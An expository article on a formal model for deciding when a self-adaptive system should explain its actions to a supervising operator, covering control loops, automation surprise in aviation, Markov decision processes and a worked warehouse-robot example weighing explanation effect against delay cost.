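# A formal model of explanation content, effect and cost for autonomous system behaviour

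## Self-adaptive systems, their operators and the mathematics of planning

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or structure at runtime to keep meeting its goals. One example is a website that starts extra servers when traffic rises. Many such systems still have an operator, a person who supervises the system or carries out tasks for it. An operator who does not understand what the system is doing may stop it when it is right or leave it alone when it is wrong. Explanations can help, but they take time, and the operator can draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formal model for deciding when an explanation is worth the time and the risk. The model builds on earlier work on self-adaptive software and on the mathematics of planning under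 uncertainty.

### The control loop

The usual design for a self-adaptive system goes back to IBM, which warned in 2001 that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described systems that manage themselves according to objectives set by administrators. Such a system has a managed element, which does the ordinary work (a database, say, or a printer), and an autonomic manager that controls it. The manager repeatedly monitors the element and its environment, analyses the measurements, plans a change if one is needed, and executes the plan. All four activities draw on shared knowledge, such as the system's goals and a model of how it works. The loop is commonly called MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

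*Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean at night, when electricity is cheap, or when the apartment is empty, which is usually during the day, when electricity costs more. If it cleans at night, somebody may get up and trip over it. The designers cannot determine in advance how serious this risk is, so they have the robot assume that there is no tripping hazard and give it sensors to check that assumption.

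In the loop, the knowledge consists of the two cleaning modes, the goals of low cost and safety, and the assumption. The system carries out every step without human involvement. In the monitoring step, it reads a light sensor and a sensor that registers knocks. If the room suddenly becomes bright, it concludes in the analysis step that someone is awake and that the assumption no longer holds. In the planning step, it compares the two modes again without the assumption and picks the one that cleans when the apartment is empty. It then changes the schedule in the execution step.

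### Why people stay

Whether a person should take part is disputed. In *Human in the Loop*, de Lemos (2020) points out that feedback control has always aimed to remove people from the loop, and he asks what happens once software is mature enough that people believe human involvement does more harm than good. Many current systems are some way from that point, because people know things that the sensors miss and can do work that the software cannot do, or cannot do as well.

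*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) illustrates the second reason with software that collects readings from large networks of devices at wind and solar plants. When new devices join and the existing processing computers are full, the system has to bring another computer into service. An automatic routine does this quickly but can attach only the new devices to the new computer. A human operator is slower, having to work out which devices go where, restart some machines and deploy the new one, but can also redistribute the devices already connected, which makes better use of the equipment. The better choice depends on how urgent the problem is and on the operator. Training, stress and fatigue affect whether a person succeeds, how long the task takes and whether the person is willing to start it. The paper's model therefore includes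 the operator's opportunity, willingness and capability.

That arrangement has a human in the loop, because the system needs the operator to decide or carry out some of the actions. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while the operator watches and may override it. Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second arrangement, which looks less demanding but is harder in one respect. The operator has to judge the system's decision, often quickly, from whatever the display shows, whereas an operator who reattaches devices knows what he or she is doing.

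### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Aviation researchers have studied this difficulty for decades and call it automation surprise. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, defines an automation surprise as a case in which the automation behaves differently from what the operator expects. An earlier case study by Palmer, which Li and colleagues date to 1996, has become a standard example. It came out of a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, reproduces the case almost in Palmer's words.

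The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and then received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, the autopilot function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that made the autopilot climb at whatever rate kept the airspeed constant. Three seconds later, as the aircraft neared its target altitude, the autopilot automatically switched into a mode for levelling off smoothly. This disarmed altitude capture, because the new mode now controlled the levelling off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to request a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot left the levelling-off mode and climbed as instructed, but altitude capture was no longer armed to stop it at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that height, the captain remarked, "Five thousand.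 Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, which could have put it in another aircraft's airspace in real traffic.

The captain's diagnosis was wrong. Capture had armed, and then the autopilot had disarmed it. The only sign of the danger was a window on the display changing from "ALT" to blank. The captain does not seem to have been careless. A teaching slide on the case, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, shows the pilot looking at the display and then reaching for the wheel, and the mode changes before he touches it. An explanation at the moment of the change would have come a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel, too late to stop him. But it would have come about fifteen seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet at the climb rate he had asked for, which might have been enough if he could read and understand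 it while flying.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, showed that a computer can find surprises of this kind before any pilot encounters them. They wrote down a plausible mental model, a pilot's understanding of how the autopilot behaves, as three states with rules for moving between them: holding an altitude, capture active, and capture not active. The real autopilot has four states, because "capture active" covers two conditions in which it responds differently when the pilot touches the controls. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows, can then search for a sequence after which the mental model and the real autopilot no longer match. In Rushby's version, the search took 0.24 seconds and found the same sequence that had occurred in the simulator. When he applied a repair that Palmer and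 a colleague had suggested, the program found a different surprise in the repaired design.

Rushby then added a forgetful pilot and a light that shows whether capture is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, the search finds no surprise in the revised design. But his model has the pilot read the light and act in a single step, whereas in the simulator the trouble arose between reading and acting. He also acknowledges that such a model covers only a small part of human thinking and leaves out, for example, excessive demands on an operator's attention.

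The surprise comes more slowly in Bencomo and colleagues' story of the robot vacuum cleaner, whose owners find that it costs more to run than they expected. The robot is working properly, but the owners keep getting up at night and turning on the lights, so it keeps moving its work to the daytime. If the robot explained this, they would still be unhappy with the bill, but they could ask for the right change, which is for the robot to switch to daytime only after two interruptions in a row. Bencomo and colleagues concluded more generally that a self-adaptive system can earn its users' confidence, and help its developers resolve surprises, only if it can explain itself in terms of its requirements and the history of its adaptations. Any general argument for explanation has to deal with both the owners, who can read an explanation at leisure, and the captain, who could not.

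### Planning with probabilities

Rushby's kind of model checking establishes whether something bad can happen. Choosing between actions also requires knowing how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. Probabilistic model checking provides this by exhaustively calculating, over a model with probabilities, how likely an outcome is or the best expected reward.

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) applies quantitative verification to a medical service that analyses patients' data and sometimes raises an alarm. The analysis fails with probability 0.0015, 12% of successful analyses call for an alarm, and the alarm fails with probability 0.04. The probability that a request for analysis ends in a failed alarm is therefore 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.0048, just within the required limit of 0.005. If monitoring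 shows that the alarm's failure rate has risen to 0.042, the result is 0.00503, which exceeds the limit, and the system should look for another alarm provider.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to that model, in which only chance determines what happens. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of what follows each action, and rewards, which are numbers that count for or against what happens along the way. Here the rewards along a course of events add up to its utility, a number measuring how well the outcome meets the system's goals. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

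The vacuum cleaner needs only three states: dirty, interrupted and clean. Using invented numbers, suppose a clean apartment is worth 10. Each attempt at night carries a penalty of 1 for electricity, a daytime run carries a penalty of 4, and each time someone gets up and meets the robot in the dark carries a penalty of 3. After one interruption the household is probably restless, so a second is more likely.

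| State | Action | Electricity | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Clean at night | 1 | Clean with probability 0.8, interrupted with 0.2 |
| Dirty | Clean when empty | 4 | Clean for certain |
| Interrupted | Clean at night | 1 | Clean with probability 0.5, interrupted again with 0.5 |
| Interrupted | Clean when empty | 4 | Clean for certain |

Under the policy "try cleaning at night first, and switch to daytime after an interruption", the first night succeeds with probability 0.8, for a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. It fails with probability 0.2, for a utility of 10 − 1 − 3 − 4 = 2. The expected reward is the probability-weighted average, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Always cleaning in the daytime yields 6, and persisting at night whatever happens yields 7.4.

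With two decisions one can simply list the policies. Their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so a model checker such as PRISM, the tool that Calinescu and colleagues used, needs a better method. A standard one is value iteration, which works out the value V of each state (the best expected reward from there onwards) by applying one equation repeatedly:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

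Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next states. The robot receives the 10 points when it finishes, and the value of a clean apartment stays at 0 because it needs no further action.

The calculation starts with every value at 0. On the first pass, cleaning at night from the dirty state gives −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.4, compared with 6 for daytime. From the interrupted state, night gives 2.5 and daytime gives 6. The second pass uses these new values, so night from the dirty state gives 6.4 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. Night from the interrupted state gives 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5, still below 6. A third pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops. The best expected reward from a dirty apartment is 7.6, and the best policy takes the highest-valued action in each state. A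 modeller can also express the problem in costs and minimise the expected total, which is 2.4.

The answer covers every possibility in the model, but it is no more reliable than the model's numbers. If the chance of a second interruption were 0.4 instead of 0.5, persisting at night would become the better choice after an interruption. For a real system, somebody has to estimate such probabilities, and those that describe people are the hardest to obtain. Running time can also be a problem. In 2012, Calinescu and colleagues reported acceptable running times for small and medium-sized systems, but thought that larger ones would need faster algorithms.

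A stochastic game is an MDP in which two or more players control different choices. It suits cases where part of the world does not follow known probabilities, or where a designer prefers not to rely on them. Suppose a second player, the household, can set the chance of an interruption on any night anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. To get the best result it can guarantee, the robot must assume 0.5. The first night is then worth 2.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5, so cleaning in the daytime from the start, worth 6, becomes the better choice. Cámara and colleagues used such games to analyse how a system, its operators and its environment interact.

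A planning model can include giving an explanation as one more action. Explaining takes time and changes the probability that the operator will step in, rightly or wrongly. Li and colleagues start from the observation that it is not always obvious whether explaining will improve overall utility. This raises the question of whether the system can calculate in advance if an explanation will help or harm.

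## The three parts of the model: content, effect and cost

*Explanations for human-on-the-loop* describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost, so that a system can use a planning model to calculate whether to explain. The content is the information about the system's behaviour that the explanation conveys. The effect is how the explanation changes the operator's knowledge and, through that, the operator's decisions. The cost is whatever explaining makes worse. The abstract lists two costs, delayed actions and the possibility that the operator makes a bad judgement.

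That seven-page paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a 26-page journal article, keeps its definition and makes one step more explicit. The 2020 abstract described helping the operator understand the system's decisions and "calibrate confidence", which means trusting the system as far as it deserves. In the 2022 version, an explanation improves what the operator knows about the system, which may in turn improve the operator's ability to intervene and, if necessary, override it. The effect therefore has two stages, and the second is uncertain because an operator can learn something true and still make a worse decision than before.

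The definition changes slightly when the operator has tasks to carry out. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) characterise explanations by their impact on the operator's ability to take part in adaptive actions, such as physical changes that software cannot make. This is still an effect on what the operator does, but it concerns how well they carry out a task, whereas with a human on the loop it concerns whether they let the system continue.

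### A robot and a blocked aisle

Suppose a controller directs the robots in a warehouse. Robot 7 has stopped at the entrance to aisle 4. The controller has marked that aisle as blocked and plans to send the robot down aisle 5 instead. The operator has a map of every robot's planned route and a camera that covers the aisles. The robot pauses briefly and then takes the new route, unless the operator overrides the change and keeps it to aisle 4.

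The rerouting is wrong if the robot could get through aisle 4 immediately or after a short wait, and right otherwise. An intervention is a needed override if the rerouting was wrong and a mistaken override if it was right. Either can happen even when no explanation is given, because the operator can see the new route on the map and may object to it.

The controller can also display a short explanation: "Robot 7 will take aisle 5 because aisle 4 is blocked." A long explanation begins with the same sentence and continues: "Its laser scanner has shown an object across the full width of the aisle for 20 seconds. Waiting at the junction would probably take longer."

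| | Silence | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it conveys | Nothing beyond the route on the map | The action and its reason | The action, its reason, the sensor evidence and the rejected alternative |
| What the operator can judge | Whether the route looks odd | Whether the camera shows a blocked aisle 4 | Also whether the evidence supports the reason, and whether waiting would be better |
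| What it takes to read | Nothing, though the operator may go looking for a reason | 11 words | 38 words |

From the short explanation, the operator mainly learns where to look. If the camera shows a fallen pallet in aisle 4, the operator can accept the controller's decision, and if it shows an empty floor, the operator can override it. But the camera may show a loose sheet of plastic wrapping hanging across the aisle, which a robot could push through. With only the short explanation, the operator has to guess whether the controller is reacting to the wrapping or to something out of view. The long explanation makes the guess easier because it includes a reading across the full width of the aisle, which a hanging sheet would account for. The rejected alternative is useful to an operator who can see a colleague arriving to clear the aisle, which the controller cannot detect.

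Explanations can contain much more than this. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) lists six things to cover: the goal, the decision, its expected consequences, the reasonable alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and what would follow from different priorities. In one example, a robot takes a two-minute corridor with a 0.05 probability of collision because another corridor would save a minute but raise that probability to 0.2.

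Garlan's list omits sensor evidence, which may be the most useful item for the warehouse operator. His six items explain why a plan is good given what the planner's model contains. If the controller has wrongly marked aisle 4 as blocked, it can compare routes correctly and still be wrong to reroute. An operator who reads only about the comparison can't notice the mistake, although the camera would show it.

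### From sentences to a Markov decision process

*Explanations for human-on-the-loop* uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, for its calculations, so content, effect and cost must take a form that PRISM can process. The notation below is a reconstruction for an ordinary MDP, not the paper's own.

Content can be a set of items. Silence is the empty set, the short explanation is {action, reason}, and the long one is {action, reason, evidence, alternative}. Each set labels one choice open to the controller. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) treats an explanation as a tactic, an action available to a self-adaptive system, like starting a server. The warehouse model's single choice, "reroute", now becomes three: reroute silently, with the short explanation, or with the long one.

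The model checker never interprets the sentences. Their content comes from the knowledge in the control loop, here the plan, the sensor log and the comparison of alternatives, so the controller can explain only what that knowledge covers. If a fixed rule had sent the robot to aisle 5 without any comparison, there would be no rejected alternative to report.

The effect needs a variable for the operator's knowledge, k. Reading content c changes k into a new state of knowledge k′, and two probabilities depend on it:

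- n(k), the probability that the operator overrides when the rerouting is wrong
- m(k), the probability that the operator overrides when the rerouting is right

The effect of the explanation is the change from n(k) and m(k) to n(k′) and m(k′). The MDP uses these numbers in the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). An ideal operator would have n = 1 and m = 0. An explanation that only made the operator more suspicious would raise both numbers, and one that only reassured the operator would lower both. An explanation calibrates confidence when it widens the gap between them, so that whether the operator intervenes depends more on whether the system is wrong.

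The order of events in the model matters because the controller has only a sensor reading, not the true condition of the aisle. If the true condition were part of the state in which the controller chooses, the calculation would return a policy that reroutes the robot only when aisle 4 is impassable. That policy would never need correcting, but no real controller could follow it. A simple remedy is to have the controller choose first, then determine the aisle's condition at random, using a probability based on the sensor reading, and then have the operator respond.

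Cost is a number, most simply a fixed deduction from the immediate reward r(s, a) for the time the robot waits and the attention the operator gives. A fixed deduction is too crude if the harm from a delay depends on when it happens. For example, another robot may arrive behind robot 7 while the operator reads, so the same ten seconds hold up two robots. A model with a clock can represent this. *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* cites work on probabilistic timed automata, which are roughly MDPs with clocks, but its own model may not include clocks.

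The number of words is only a rough guide to this cost. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) compared several ways of explaining a robot's route across a grid, and measured how long people took to answer survey questions about it. As one would expect, people took less time with an explanation of only the critical points than with one of the entire path, but they also understood less. Contrastive explanations, which set a choice against an alternative, on the whole improved understanding and also reduced the burden. The time measured includes thinking as well as reading, so it is probably a better guide than word count for a waiting robot, which has to wait for both. The sentence about the rejected alternative takes time to read, but it could save the operator some of that time in thinking.

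Giving no explanation also has a cost. *Efficiently Explained*, which models the mental workload of a passenger in an automated vehicle, notes that a passenger who gets no explanation for an unfamiliar manoeuvre may start searching the surroundings for the reason, which also takes mental effort. An operator who sees robot 7 change its route on the map may likewise look through several camera views to find out why, which could easily take longer than reading 11 words. The cost of an explanation should therefore be measured relative to the cost of silence, and for attention the difference can be negative.

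### Counting a bad judgement once

Both abstracts list delay and a possible bad judgement as costs of explaining. But a bad judgement is a decision by the operator, and the effect already covers the operator's decisions. A modeller who follows the wording literally can therefore subtract the same loss twice.

Suppose the long explanation makes the operator doubt a correct rerouting, perhaps because 20 seconds seems a short time to judge by. The probability of a mistaken override rises from m₀ to m₁. Let L be the loss when such an override keeps robot 7 waiting at a blocked aisle. In the cases where the rerouting is right, the model checker multiplies L by m₁ instead of the m₀ it would use under silence. This alone lowers the expected reward by (m₁ − m₀) × L. If the modeller also includes this amount in the deduction for explaining, the total falls by twice the true amount, and the system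 will sometimes stay silent when it should explain.

One can avoid this by imagining that the operator makes the same decision with the explanation as without it. Any loss that remains is cost. Delay and attention are therefore costs, because the robot has still waited and the operator has still spent time reading. The loss from the mistaken override belongs to the effect, because there is no additional override if the decision does not change. The possibility of a bad judgement still counts against explaining, as the abstracts require, but through the probabilities.

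A modeller could instead count the additional mistaken overrides in the cost and leave them out of the probabilities. The total would be the same, and this would be closer to the published wording, but it quickly gets awkward. An explanation can also prevent mistaken overrides, which would then have to appear as a negative cost. It can discourage a needed override by making a wrong decision sound well founded, and this is also a bad judgement, but one that leads to a failure to intervene. The probabilities would also no longer describe what operators do, so nobody could check them by watching operators. Li, Cámara and colleagues mention only delayed actions when they introduce the costs of explaining, which fits counting mistaken overrides in the probabilities, but they give delay only as an example.

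The line between effect and cost also depends on how much of the warehouse the model covers. For example, the operator might miss an alarm from another robot while reading about robot 7. If the model contains only robot 7, the missed alarm cannot appear among its outcomes, so the modeller has to include an allowance for it in the cost of attention. If the model contains both robots, it already includes the loss, because reading changes the probability that the operator responds to the alarm. The modeller then has to remove the allowance from the cost of attention to avoid counting the loss twice.

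### Different content, same calculation

Once the modeller has set the effect and cost of an explanation, the calculation no longer uses its content. For example, the controller could draw a red bar across aisle 4 on the map instead of displaying the short sentence. If operators respond to both in the same way and spend the same time on each, the bar and the sentence have the same value in the calculation, and the controller can use either.

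The modeller needs to know only how often the operator intervenes and how long it takes, both of which an observer can measure, and not what the operator thinks. This takes much less work than the approach of Rushby and his colleagues, who had to write out a pilot's mental model state by state. It also puts a sentence, a picture and a warning tone on the same scale, which would be difficult if one had to compare their meanings.

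Choosing explanations only by effect and cost leaves some things out, most seriously truth. The false explanation "Aisle 4 is closed for cleaning" might lead operators to accept a correct rerouting as readily as the real reason does. If it also took less time to read, it would score better. Neither effect nor cost rules out false statements, so the designer has to exclude them in advance, for instance by allowing only statements that match the controller's records. Even then, a selection of true statements can mislead, and it can still score well if it produces good decisions in the case at hand.

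A model can also easily omit the value of knowledge that becomes useful later. An operator who has read about the scanner's 20-second reading, and then found only plastic wrapping in the aisle, knows that the scanner needs adjusting. The owners of the robot vacuum cleaner were in a similar position, because they needed a better rule. A model that ends when robot 7 delivers its load leaves out the value of this knowledge. The modeller can include it by keeping k in the state after the delivery and adding later incidents. Two explanations are then interchangeable only if they lead to the same decisions, at the same cost, in every later situation that the model covers. This makes the model larger, with more probabilities to estimate.

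The model is also difficult to apply in practice because the probabilities for one explanation do not yield those for another. The four items in the warehouse example allow 16 combinations, counting silence, and Garlan's six would allow 64. Each combination needs its own values for n, m and the reading time, because no rule derives them from the content. Adding up the contributions of the items would not work, since the sensor evidence may be very helpful next to the reason and nearly meaningless without it. A designer would presumably prepare a handful of explanations and estimate the numbers for those, and the calculation would find only the best of them.

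### The same words for different operators

If the operator saw a pallet fall across aisle 4 a minute ago, neither explanation will have any effect on the operator's decisions, but the operator still has to read the text. An operator who has just come on duty may learn from the same 11 words where to point the camera.

Prior knowledge can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose only plastic wrapping hangs in the aisle, so the robot is wrong to reroute. An experienced operator who knows that wrapping can cause false laser scanner readings reads the long explanation, recognises the problem and overrides. A newcomer who was about to override because of the camera picture may take the scanner reading as proof of a solid obstacle and let the rerouting stand. In that case, the long explanation raises n for the experienced operator and lowers it for the newcomer. Its effect therefore depends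 on both the explanation and the operator, which is why the notation above includes k.

*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) reaches a similar view from a different starting point. Under its definition, a person needs an explanation only when their model and beliefs cannot account for what has happened, and the explanation works by extending those beliefs. This covers the operator who saw the pallet fall. But an operator who assumes that robot 7 is on its way to recharge already has a false account of the new route, and so would not need an explanation under that definition. In the model of content, effect and cost, an explanation could still have a large effect on this operator, because effect is measured only by the change in decisions.

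If the effect depends on the operator, the system needs some information about who is on duty. Garlan and Schmerl base the decision to explain on knowledge of the operator's capability and the cost of generating the explanation. Vázquez et al. (2026) suggest that a self-adaptive explanation system could draw on user profiles and prior knowledge. Robrecht and Kopp's software, *SNAPE*, builds a model of the listener during the interaction. Using an average for all operators would be simpler but can hide differences between them. If the long explanation helps experienced operators about as much as it harms newcomers, it will seem to have no effect on needed overrides, when the better policy is to give it only to experienced operators.

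The operator's knowledge also changes from one incident to the next. Repeating an explanation five minutes later has less effect because the operator already knows what it conveys, so the model has to carry k forward from one decision to the next. But later events can displace an early explanation from a passenger's limited working memory, as *Efficiently Explained* notes, so an explanation that arrives well before the operator needs it may have little effect on the decision.

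The controller cannot observe any of this directly. It has a record of what it displayed, but not of what the operator read. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* with notices that prepare an operator for a coming task. They express the effect of a notice as the operator's understanding of the task's context, and they account for both the operator's training and the possibility that the operator ignores the notice.

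The warehouse model can borrow the idea. Let q be the probability that the operator reads the explanation, n₀ the probability of a needed override without it, and n₁ the probability after reading it. If an operator who ignores the text behaves as under silence, the probability of a needed override is

q × n₁ + (1 − q) × n₀

and the same formula holds for mistaken overrides, with m₀ and m₁. If the operator reads only half of all explanations, the average effect is half as large. The delay does not shrink in the same way. Unless the controller can tell that the operator is not reading, robot 7 waits at the junction for the full time in every case.

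## Calculating when an explanation is worth giving

An explanation is worth giving when its expected utility is higher than that of silence and of every other available explanation. *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* uses a model checker for this comparison, but algebra is enough when there is only one decision and at most one override. The rule derived below is a simplification for that case and does not come from the paper.

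### A rule for one decision

Suppose the system has chosen an action, and the operator will either let it stand or override it. The rule needs six quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is wrong
- a, the probability of a needed override if the action is wrong
- b, the probability of a mistaken override if the action is right
- L, the loss if a wrong action stands
- M, the loss if the operator overrides a right action
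- c, the cost of explaining, measured relative to silence

Here a and b replace n(k) and m(k), with a subscript of 0 for silence and 1 for explaining. M is the loss from a mistaken override, written as L in the double-counting example.

A loss can arise in two ways. The action may be wrong and the operator lets it stand, which has probability p(1 − a), or the action may be right and the operator overrides it, which has probability (1 − p)b. The expected losses are therefore:

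Silence: p(1 − a₀)L + (1 − p)b₀M

Explaining: p(1 − a₁)L + (1 − p)b₁M + c

Explaining is better than silence when its expected loss is smaller. Subtracting one line from the other gives the rule:

**p(a₁ − a₀)L − (1 − p)(b₁ − b₀)M > c**

The first term is the gain from additional needed overrides, and the second is the harm from additional mistaken ones. The difference has to exceed the cost. If the explanation makes both kinds of override more likely, one can solve for p and get a threshold above which explaining beats silence:

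p > [c + (b₁ − b₀)M] / [(a₁ − a₀)L + (b₁ − b₀)M]

The rule assumes that a needed override prevents the whole loss. If an override comes too late for that, L should be only the part of the loss that it prevents.

### Three choices in the warehouse

Suppose robot 7 is carrying an urgent order that will miss its lorry if the robot takes aisle 5. The loss from an unnecessary detour is then L = 100. If aisle 4 really is blocked, the order will miss the lorry anyway, and overriding the detour only keeps the robot at the junction for longer, a loss of M = 20. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

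| | a | b | c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 + 59p |
| Short explanation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 + 39p |
| Long explanation | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2 | 4 + 18p |

The expected loss for silence, for example, is p × 0.6 × 100 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20, which simplifies to 1 + 59p. Silence is best until p reaches 0.05, where its expected loss equals that of the short explanation (1 + 59p = 2 + 39p). The short explanation is then best until p reaches about 0.095, where its expected loss equals that of the long one (2 + 39p = 4 + 18p). The long explanation is best above that.

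The long explanation has a lower expected loss than silence from p = 0.073 upwards, but it is warranted only if its expected loss is also lower than that of the short explanation. At p = 0.08 the expected losses are 5.72 for silence, 5.12 for the short explanation and 5.44 for the long one, so the long explanation satisfies the inequality but is not warranted.

Suppose the cost of a mistaken override, M, rises from 20 to 60, perhaps because robot 7 would be blocking a busy junction. The threshold for the short explanation stays at 0.05, because this explanation does not make mistaken overrides more likely. The threshold for the long one rises from 0.095 to 0.174, because it doubles their probability. With M back at 20, if the short explanation cost 1.5 instead of 1, it would not be the best choice at any value of p. The controller should then switch directly from silence to the long explanation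 at p = 0.073.

Both of these explanations encourage the operator to intervene, so they become more useful as p rises. An explanation that mainly reassures becomes less useful as p rises. Suppose the controller can put a green tick beside the new route at a cost of 0.5, and the tick lowers a to 0.3 and b to 0.01. Showing the tick is better than giving no explanation only when p is below about 0.028. A system that follows the rule will therefore reassure its operator when its estimate of error is lowest, which is sensible only if the estimate is good.

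The thresholds also depend on the operator, and *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* includes the operator's personality traits in calculating how much to explain. If a tired operator gets less out of the long explanation, so that a is 0.65 instead of 0.8, the threshold for preferring it to the short one rises from 0.095 to 0.33.

### What happens while the operator reads

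A model with many steps can replace the fixed cost c with what happens in the warehouse during the delay.

Each step lasts five seconds. The operator needs two steps to deal with the short explanation and four for the long one, and each robot standing at the junction costs 0.5 per step. If only robot 7 is waiting, the short explanation costs 1 and the long one 2, as before. But now another robot may arrive behind it in each step, with probability 0.25. The controller may also have noticed the blockage while robot 7 was still on its way, so that the operator can read while the robot drives.

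```
STATE
  phase     choosing, reading, responding or finished
  distance  steps until robot 7 reaches the junction (0 to 4)
  text      none, short or long
  left      steps of reading still to come
  queue     robots held up behind robot 7 (0 to 6)

CHOICES, when phase = choosing
  silence:  text = none;              phase = responding
  short:    text = short;  left = 2;  phase = reading
  long:     text = long;   left = 4;  phase = reading
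  wait:     only if distance > 0;     distance = distance - 1

EACH STEP, when phase = reading
  if distance > 0:
      distance = distance - 1
  otherwise:
      cost 0.5 x (1 + queue)
      with probability 0.25: queue = queue + 1 (at most 6)
  left = left - 1
  if left = 0: phase = responding

OUTCOME, when phase = responding
  with probability p x (1 - a[text]):   cost 100
  with probability (1 - p) x b[text]:   cost 20
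  otherwise:                            cost 0
  phase = finished

QUERY
  Rmin=? [ F phase = finished ]
```

The query computes the lowest expected total cost by the time the incident is over. R stands for reward, a term PRISM also uses for costs, and F means "eventually". For a stochastic game, the query also specifies the player whose choices the model checker should optimise. Garlan shows a query of this form and describes the result as a number and a strategy, which is a policy for that player. Li, Cámara and colleagues used PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for such games, to decide when a planned adaptation should include explanation.

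As before, the controller chooses without knowing the aisle's true condition. The model determines that condition in the last step, along with the operator's response.

With p = 0.12, the expected losses are as follows.

| Position of robot 7 | Robots behind it | Silence | Short | Long | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps away | 0 | 8.08 | 5.68 | 4.16 | Long |
| At the junction | 0 | 8.08 | 6.81 | 6.91 | Short |
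| At the junction | 1 | 8.08 | 7.81 | 8.91 | Short |
| At the junction | 2 | 8.08 | 8.81 | 10.91 | Silence |

The one-step rule would have selected the long explanation in all four cases. That choice is right when the robot is four steps away, because the operator finishes reading just as the robot arrives. At the junction, the chance that other robots will arrive makes the short explanation slightly better. Once two other robots are waiting, neither explanation is worth the delay.

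The policy therefore determines both when to explain and what to say. In this version, it never waits, because waiting reduces the operator's reading time without giving the controller any new information. That would change if the robot's scanner sent better readings as it came closer. A clear reading might show that no explanation was needed, and the model checker would calculate whether that possibility justified the risk of explaining too late.

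The same structure works for other systems. In a water plant, the variable that changes while someone reads the explanation could be the level in a tank that keeps filling. A ten-second delay would do almost no harm until the tank was nearly full, and a great deal after that. Neither a fixed value of c nor a fixed cost per second can express this.

The model checker finds the best policy for one value of p at a time. A designer can run the calculation in advance for a range of values and have the controller look up the answer, so computing time doesn't add to the delay.

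### Why free evidence can do harm

In the warehouse, the long explanation can be worse than silence even if it costs nothing. With c = 0 and p = 0.02, its expected loss is 2.36, compared with 2.18 for silence. This may seem to contradict the statistician I. J. Good's proof, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

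The proof depends on the order of two operations. Let f(j, k) be the contribution that act j makes to expected utility in the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Someone who has to act without seeing the evidence must choose one act for all cases, and the best achievable result is

max over j of Σₖ f(j, k)

Someone who sees the evidence first can choose a different act for each k, and achieves

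Σₖ max over j of f(j, k)

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because choosing the same act every time is still possible. It is larger if the evidence would ever make a different act better.

Suppose that in the warehouse example, the long explanation, read alongside the camera picture, makes the rerouting look wrong in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and in 10% of the cases where it is right. At p = 0.08, an ideal operator with no evidence lets the rerouting stand, for an expected loss of 8. With the evidence, the operator overrides whenever the rerouting looks wrong, and the expected loss falls to 0.08 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.92 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.44. At p = 0.02, the expected loss is 2 if the operator lets every rerouting stand and 2.36 if the operator overrides whenever one looks wrong. An ideal operator who read the explanation would let the rerouting stand even when it looked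 wrong, because errors are so rare that most apparent errors are false alarms. The operator in the warehouse example overrides anyway, so the explanation does harm even at zero cost.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must leave the world and the available acts unchanged. He illustrates the second requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The reasoner must also be certain to draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who updates his beliefs correctly and then picks the worst option. The warehouse operator breaks the same assumption through a much more ordinary mistake, overlooking how rarely the controller is wrong.

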